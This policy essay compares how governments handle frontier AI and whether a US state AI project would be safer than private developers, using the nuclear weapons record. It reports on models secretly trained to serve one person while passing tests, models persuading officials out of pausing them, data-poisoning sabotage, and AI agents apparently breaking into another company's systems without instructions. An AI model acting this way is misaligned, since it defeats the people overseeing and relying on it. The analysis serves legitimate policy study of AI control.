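### Europe, Britain, India and the Gulf

The European Union chose binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 covers any general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the largest models, generally those that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' weights. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. The Act's stated aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to give companies one set of rules across the Union. The EU is also paying for public computing centres, which it calls AI factories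 and gigafactories, so that European researchers and start-ups depend less on American cloud providers. It does not own a leading developer, though France's public investment bank holds a small stake in Mistral, the strongest European developer. European governments, including Britain's, signed about $3.7 billion in AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, roughly what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now invest in two days.

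Britain chose to test models. In 2023 the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, with the stated aim of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Developers agree to give it access to their models, often before release, but it can't block a launch. The government also treats data centres as critical national infrastructure, as Kalash notes. Parliament put atomic energy under a minister's control in 1946, but in 2014 Britain let Google buy DeepMind, then perhaps the best AI laboratory in the world. DeepMind had almost no products at the time, and few officials anywhere thought AI was a matter of national security.

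India chose a partnership. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, much of it for computing. A year later it picked Sarvam AI to build a model for Indian languages and promised it the use of about 4,000 Nvidia chips. The government says it wants AI that India controls and that works in its own languages. Kalash thinks the reported stake in Sarvam matters for the principle that a state may ask for equity when public computing helped to create the value. India's claim is stronger than the one Bernie Sanders can make against OpenAI on the basis of training data, because the Indian government can point to the chips it paid for.

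The Gulf states chose to own stakes in AI companies, mostly as investors. The United Arab Emirates' MGX, one of the backers of Stargate, has bought shares in several American developers, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and AI models. Both governments say they want their economies to depend less on oil. Abu Dhabi also has a state laboratory, the Technology Innovation Institute, whose Falcon 180B was briefly among the best models with public weights in September 2023, before private developers passed it. Falcon shows that a rich government can get near the front by renting enough chips, but staying there has been much harder.

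### What the comparison rules out

None of the European, British or Indian governments had a company like OpenAI to seize, so we can't tell from their cases what they would have done with one. Buying Mistral or Sarvam would have given a government a useful national supplier, but not control of the technology. The Gulf states own much of their AI industry, but they also own much of the rest of their economies.

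China has several developers close to the frontier and could take over any of them within a week, but it has left their founders in control. Neither American law nor American beliefs about markets can therefore be the main reason that states do not own frontier AI. Campaign money also looks less important, because Chinese companies have no elections to influence, though they do lobby officials.

One weakness in the case is that China may leave the companies in private hands because it has so little to gain from owning them. Altman can sue the government, criticise it and take his money abroad. Liang cannot safely do the first two, and he may need permission to travel. A state with that much power over a founder gets most of the benefits of ownership without having to run the business. China does exert more control than the United States. It requires models to be registered and limits where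 researchers may go, and American courts would probably strike down anything very similar. The law explains a good part of why Washington has less control over its developers than Beijing does, even if it doesn't explain why neither government owns them.

The two countries' choices are also not fully independent. Chinese officials could see that private companies had built the best American models, and they may have concluded that a state laboratory would fall further behind.

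Another reason for caution is that Beijing may not regard AI as the equivalent of the bomb. RAND found that Chinese leaders talk about AI mainly as a way to improve factories, hospitals and the armed forces, and much less about a race to AGI. Liang, by contrast, keeps telling investors that he is pursuing AGI, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). If China's leaders believed him, they might not let him keep 84 percent of the votes.

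## Whether a state project would be safer or more dangerous

A Chinese or American government takeover of the country's AI developers might well not make anyone safer. Among democracies, the United States has the longest record of owning something comparably dangerous, its nuclear weapons. The government kept bombs out of private hands, but it also contaminated large areas of land and hid much of what it had done.

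### The government's record with nuclear technology

As far as anyone knows, no private person or group has ever obtained a nuclear weapon. State ownership is part of the reason, though the difficulty of making fissile material has probably mattered more. State ownership did not prevent the loss of material or secrets. In 1965 inspectors found that NUMEC, a private company in Pennsylvania that processed uranium for the government, could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for three bombs. Nobody has established where it went, but the main suspect was another government, Israel's. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

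The government was much worse at protecting the public from its own plants. Hanford made plutonium from 1944 to 1987 and left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks. About a million gallons of it have leaked into the soil. In 2025 the Energy Department estimated that finishing the clean-up would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. The lower figure is about nine times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

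From 1944 to 1947, Hanford released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and can cause cancer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American nuclear power station, released about 15 curies. In December 1949, Hanford deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies in one night because the Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The public learned of these releases only in 1986, when the Energy Department published 19,000 pages of records after pressure from residents and journalists.

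Military secrecy explains only part of this. In 1947 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", whether or not it would have helped the Soviet Union build a bomb.

The 1954 Act also gave the Commission two conflicting jobs: encouraging nuclear power and policing its safety. In 1956 its own safety advisers said they lacked the information to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, would not endanger the public. The Commission approved construction anyway and at first withheld the advice. Fermi 1 partly melted down in 1966, but no one outside the plant was harmed. Around 1965 a study for the Commission found that the worst reactor accident could kill 45,000 people, and the Commission did not release it until 1973. Congress voted to break up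 the agency in 1974.

The new regulator did not oversee the weapons plants, so splitting the two jobs did not help them. Congress gave them an outside safety board only in 1988, more than forty years after Hanford opened. In June 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned bomb factory near Denver, looking for evidence of environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty.

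Private owners might have done no better. Contractors ran all of these sites, and chemical companies also poisoned plenty of land. But a government can usually fine a company or close its plant, whereas the Energy Department argued until 1984 that hazardous-waste law did not apply to its weapons sites. A federal judge in Tennessee then ruled that it did. This record suggests that a state AI project might be fairly good at keeping its models from terrorists but bad at admitting its accidents.

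### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) more directly compares a single project, probably close to the US government, with several competing ones. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls it a rough note and is unsure of its conclusions.

A merger would stop Western companies from racing one another, which would remove much of the pressure to skip tests. Some might remain, because teams inside one project can also compete. The US government encouraged such competition in its nuclear weapons program when it set up a second laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos.

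Competition can also make companies more careful. They look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 shows that a company can slow down briefly while it still has rivals.

Regulation could also restrain several companies at once. Belfield suggests that the government approve the largest training runs in advance, as it does rocket launches, and check for secret ones. Auditors could do this without seeing any of a company's data, by sending mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't return a solution in time might be in use for an undeclared run.

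The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States were two years ahead, it could stop for six months to test a dangerous model and still be well ahead, which it could not do with a two-month lead. Pooling all the West's chips might lengthen the lead and so make the country safer. But a single project would also be more bureaucratic and might innovate less, and China might merge its own developers in response. Forethought adds that Beijing might try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. It would also be politically hard to pause a project whose founders had promised to beat China, however large its lead.

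The nuclear record gives some support to the worry about China's response. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. But he was alarmed by a working weapon, and would presumably have reacted much the same if a private company such as DuPont had owned it.

A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more valuable target, and a very large one would have more staff to bribe and more buildings to guard. Forethought therefore expects a merger to improve security more against criminals and small states than against China, which has the skill to break in and would have more reason to try.

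Forethought sees the concentration of power as the clearest drawback of a single state project. Rival developers employ people who can recognise misconduct at another company and have a reason to expose it. They also have to keep selling their best models, which spreads the technology to others. A monopoly could keep its best model to itself, and it would be closer to the president, who can give far more attention to one project than to five.

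Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power. It also warns that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that does not act as its makers intend below 10 percent. Many people in the field put it higher, so Forethought has less reason than they do to accept a powerful monopoly to prevent such a catastrophe.

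### Safeguards for a state project

A government could try to design the dangers out. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for a centralised American project:

1. Reporting rules would require technical teams to inform the leadership every few months, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would go through something like CRITIC, a system that carries intelligence alerts to the president. In its first year, 1959, it cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff could also challenge safety decisions through a representative, without giving their names.
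2. Pause rules would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The official who carried out the order would have no contact with the model, in case it talked him out of it.
3. A civilian board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse the next step. A large majority would have to agree before the project trained a model, used it internally or gave it access to more systems. The staff would first have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step was acceptably safe.
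4. Auditors would check that people followed the rules. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risk did not also measure it.
5. A planning office would track China's progress and prepare for crises such as stolen weights, threats of war or an attempted coup inside the project.
6. A laboratory outside the main project would develop ways to verify a treaty limiting AI, including chips that refuse to perform forbidden calculations.
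7. Limits on automated research would stop AI from speeding up the work faster than people could supervise it. If research went 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much checking.

Several of these proposals respond to mistakes in the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to separate the planning office from the people building AI, because the builders would be tempted to exaggerate China's progress. Some of the wartime scientists later blamed their haste on wrong estimates of what Germany and the Soviet Union could do. She also wants technical experts to have a vote, because the scientists who advised the government on using the bomb against Japan did not have one.

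A single project could apply these rules without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a less cautious competitor pulls ahead.

Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for AI much more capable than people. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following her rules would therefore have to stop and wait. Waiting makes sense if the project's purpose is to develop AI carefully. But a government is more likely to start a project to beat China, which would give it a strong motive to weaken the rules.

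The board might not be able to prevent that. Its closest model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members are supposed to be independent. In June 2025, Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. Most members of the congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission became enthusiastic allies of the agency. Board members might likewise become allies of the project they oversee if they depended on the president for their jobs and believed they were in a race with China.

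Private companies have even less outside supervision at present. The White House accord of September 2026 lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor. But Congress could require most of these seven safeguards at private companies too, and a regulator that did not own the project would have less reason to excuse its failures. Forethought worries most about the dangers of concentrated power, which Hastings-Woodhouse's report does not cover, apart from planning for a coup.

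### When rulers no longer need people to obey

A ruler who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to help, or at least not to resist. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems had flown the helicopters, read the intercepted messages and run the ministries, far fewer people could have refused.

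Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take power:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them personally instead of obeying the law.
- Someone could train a model to serve him secretly while it behaved normally in tests. If that model then helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.
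- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else made do with something much weaker.

A single state project would make all three easier. It would already be close to the armed forces, and no rival company would have an equally good model that it could use to detect a hidden loyalty or resist a coup. A president would also need to control only one organisation.

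An independent developer can try to limit how a government uses its AI, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance or autonomous killing, both of which let a government act without relying on people who might refuse. In a state project, no outside supplier could have insisted on those limits. But Anthropic's refusal was a weak check, because OpenAI was willing to sign its own deal.

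Company leaders could also stage a coup, as Davidson and his co-authors recognise, and Aschenbrenner cited this danger in arguing for a government project. Voters can remove a president after four years, and courts and Congress can restrain him in the meantime. Nobody can dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, because he holds most of the votes at Meta. If the alternative is private power, many people would reasonably prefer a government they can vote out.

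But voters can punish only what they know about, and people living near Hanford waited more than thirty years to learn what the government had released over their farms. A secret AI project would weaken the main advantage elected leaders have over executives. A company that wanted to seize power would also start from a much worse position, because the government has an army and can shut off the company's electricity. People who already controlled the army and the power supply would be harder to stop.

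Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that outside experts check the models for hidden loyalties, and that several independent bodies have access to the strongest systems. A state project could adopt all three measures. For instance, Congress and the courts could each have a copy of the best model and separate staff to test it. Forethought doubts that such checks would last, since it has seen no convincing account of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

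### The threat of sabotage

Rival states might not wait to see whether the safeguards worked. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that an open attempt to monopolise superintelligence would invite attack. China would expect to be at America's mercy if an American project succeeded and might not survive if the Americans lost control of their AI, so it would have good reason to stop the project.

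The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect a worried state to escalate roughly as follows:

1. It spies on the project's staff and messages.
2. It secretly damages the training, for example by corrupting the data so that the finished model disappoints. Training is unpredictable enough that the developers might blame bad luck.
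3. It openly attacks the data centre's cooling or power supply with computer viruses.
4. It bombs the data centre or the power station.
5. It attacks or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Burying the data centre would not solve the problem. The paper estimates that doing so could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, the paper proposes making the steps clear in advance, putting large data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them to see which ones only serve ordinary customers.

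If they are right, a Manhattan Project for AI would be self-defeating. But China has no more reason to tolerate superintelligence at Google than at a government site. They also describe several corporate projects already under way as "AI Manhattan Projects". A state project might be more provocative if it declared an aim of dominance and used a single site that satellites could easily find. A government could avoid both by using several sites, inviting inspectors and promising to share the benefits.

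History also suggests that great powers are reluctant to attack one another's laboratories. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos without trying to destroy it. States that did attack nuclear programmes chose weaker opponents. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet virus later wrecked centrifuges in Iran. Cyberattacks are cheaper and easier to deny than bombing, so secret sabotage between China and the United States is plausible, but open attacks such as bombing are much less so.

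Barnett and Scher doubt that the standoff would stay stable. It requires security good enough to keep terrorists out but poor enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere. If AI came to need far fewer chips, rivals might not find the project at all. Beijing could also easily mistake an accident for sabotage if American AI agents broke into a Chinese data centre without instructions, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

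An international project would give rival states less to fear, at least if they were members. Belfield's partnership of American allies would exclude China during the years when it had most reason to worry. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how desirable an international project would be and what form would work best, but the series is unfinished, and the group does not plan to continue it.

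### Assumptions that change the answer

Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures by how much of each danger they would involve. The ratings are judgements, not calculations.

| | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Lightly regulated private development | High | High | Medium | Medium |
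| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

In the table, a national project does better than lightly regulated private development only on misuse. There is good reason to support such a project if the main fear is that terrorists will use AI to make a virus, and to oppose it if the main fear is war or dictatorship. However, strict regulation of private companies might also reduce misuse, without the extra risk of war.

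A single state project would be less likely to lose control of its AI than several equally careful companies if the companies' mistakes were independent, but about as likely if they would all make the same mistake. Suppose each of five companies has a 5 percent chance of disastrously losing control of its AI. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one company fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. An equally careful state project would have a 5 percent chance, and its risk would have to be more than four times as high before it became the more dangerous choice.

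If all five companies use similar methods and would fail for the same reason, their total risk is also about 5 percent. The single project then has no advantage, and even a small added risk of war or dictatorship makes it worse. The companies' total risk is probably somewhere in between, because they publish some of the same research and hire one another's staff, but do not train or test their models in identical ways.

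The single project might also be more reckless. Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's work in Chicago, later recalled accepting a chance of no more than three in a million that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials racing against a rival state might accept a risk above 10 percent. Five companies that each ran an independent 5 percent risk would have a combined risk of about 23 percent, so a single project with a 20 percent risk would be slightly safer. But if the companies would all fail together, their combined risk would be only 5 percent, and the project would be four times as dangerous.

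Whether people support a state project depends as much on their views of China as on their views of AI. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, yet they oppose a national project because they expect it to race. They would have more reason to support one if they thought China was too short of chips to compete, or that the US government would use a long lead to slow down. Forethought's conclusion could also change if Congress could not regulate several companies, or if security good enough to stop China were possible at only one site.

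There are also designs in between. Forethought suggests a central project that only trains and safety-tests the basic models, then shares models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which adapt them and compete for customers. Alternatively, several companies could keep developing AI but need a central body's permission to train significantly more capable models. Forethought thinks that how well either arrangement is carried out would matter more than the number of projects.

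The safety of a state project also depends heavily on who runs it, and its supporters cannot choose who that is for long. If Congress set up a project in 2027, control would pass to whoever won the 2028 presidential election.
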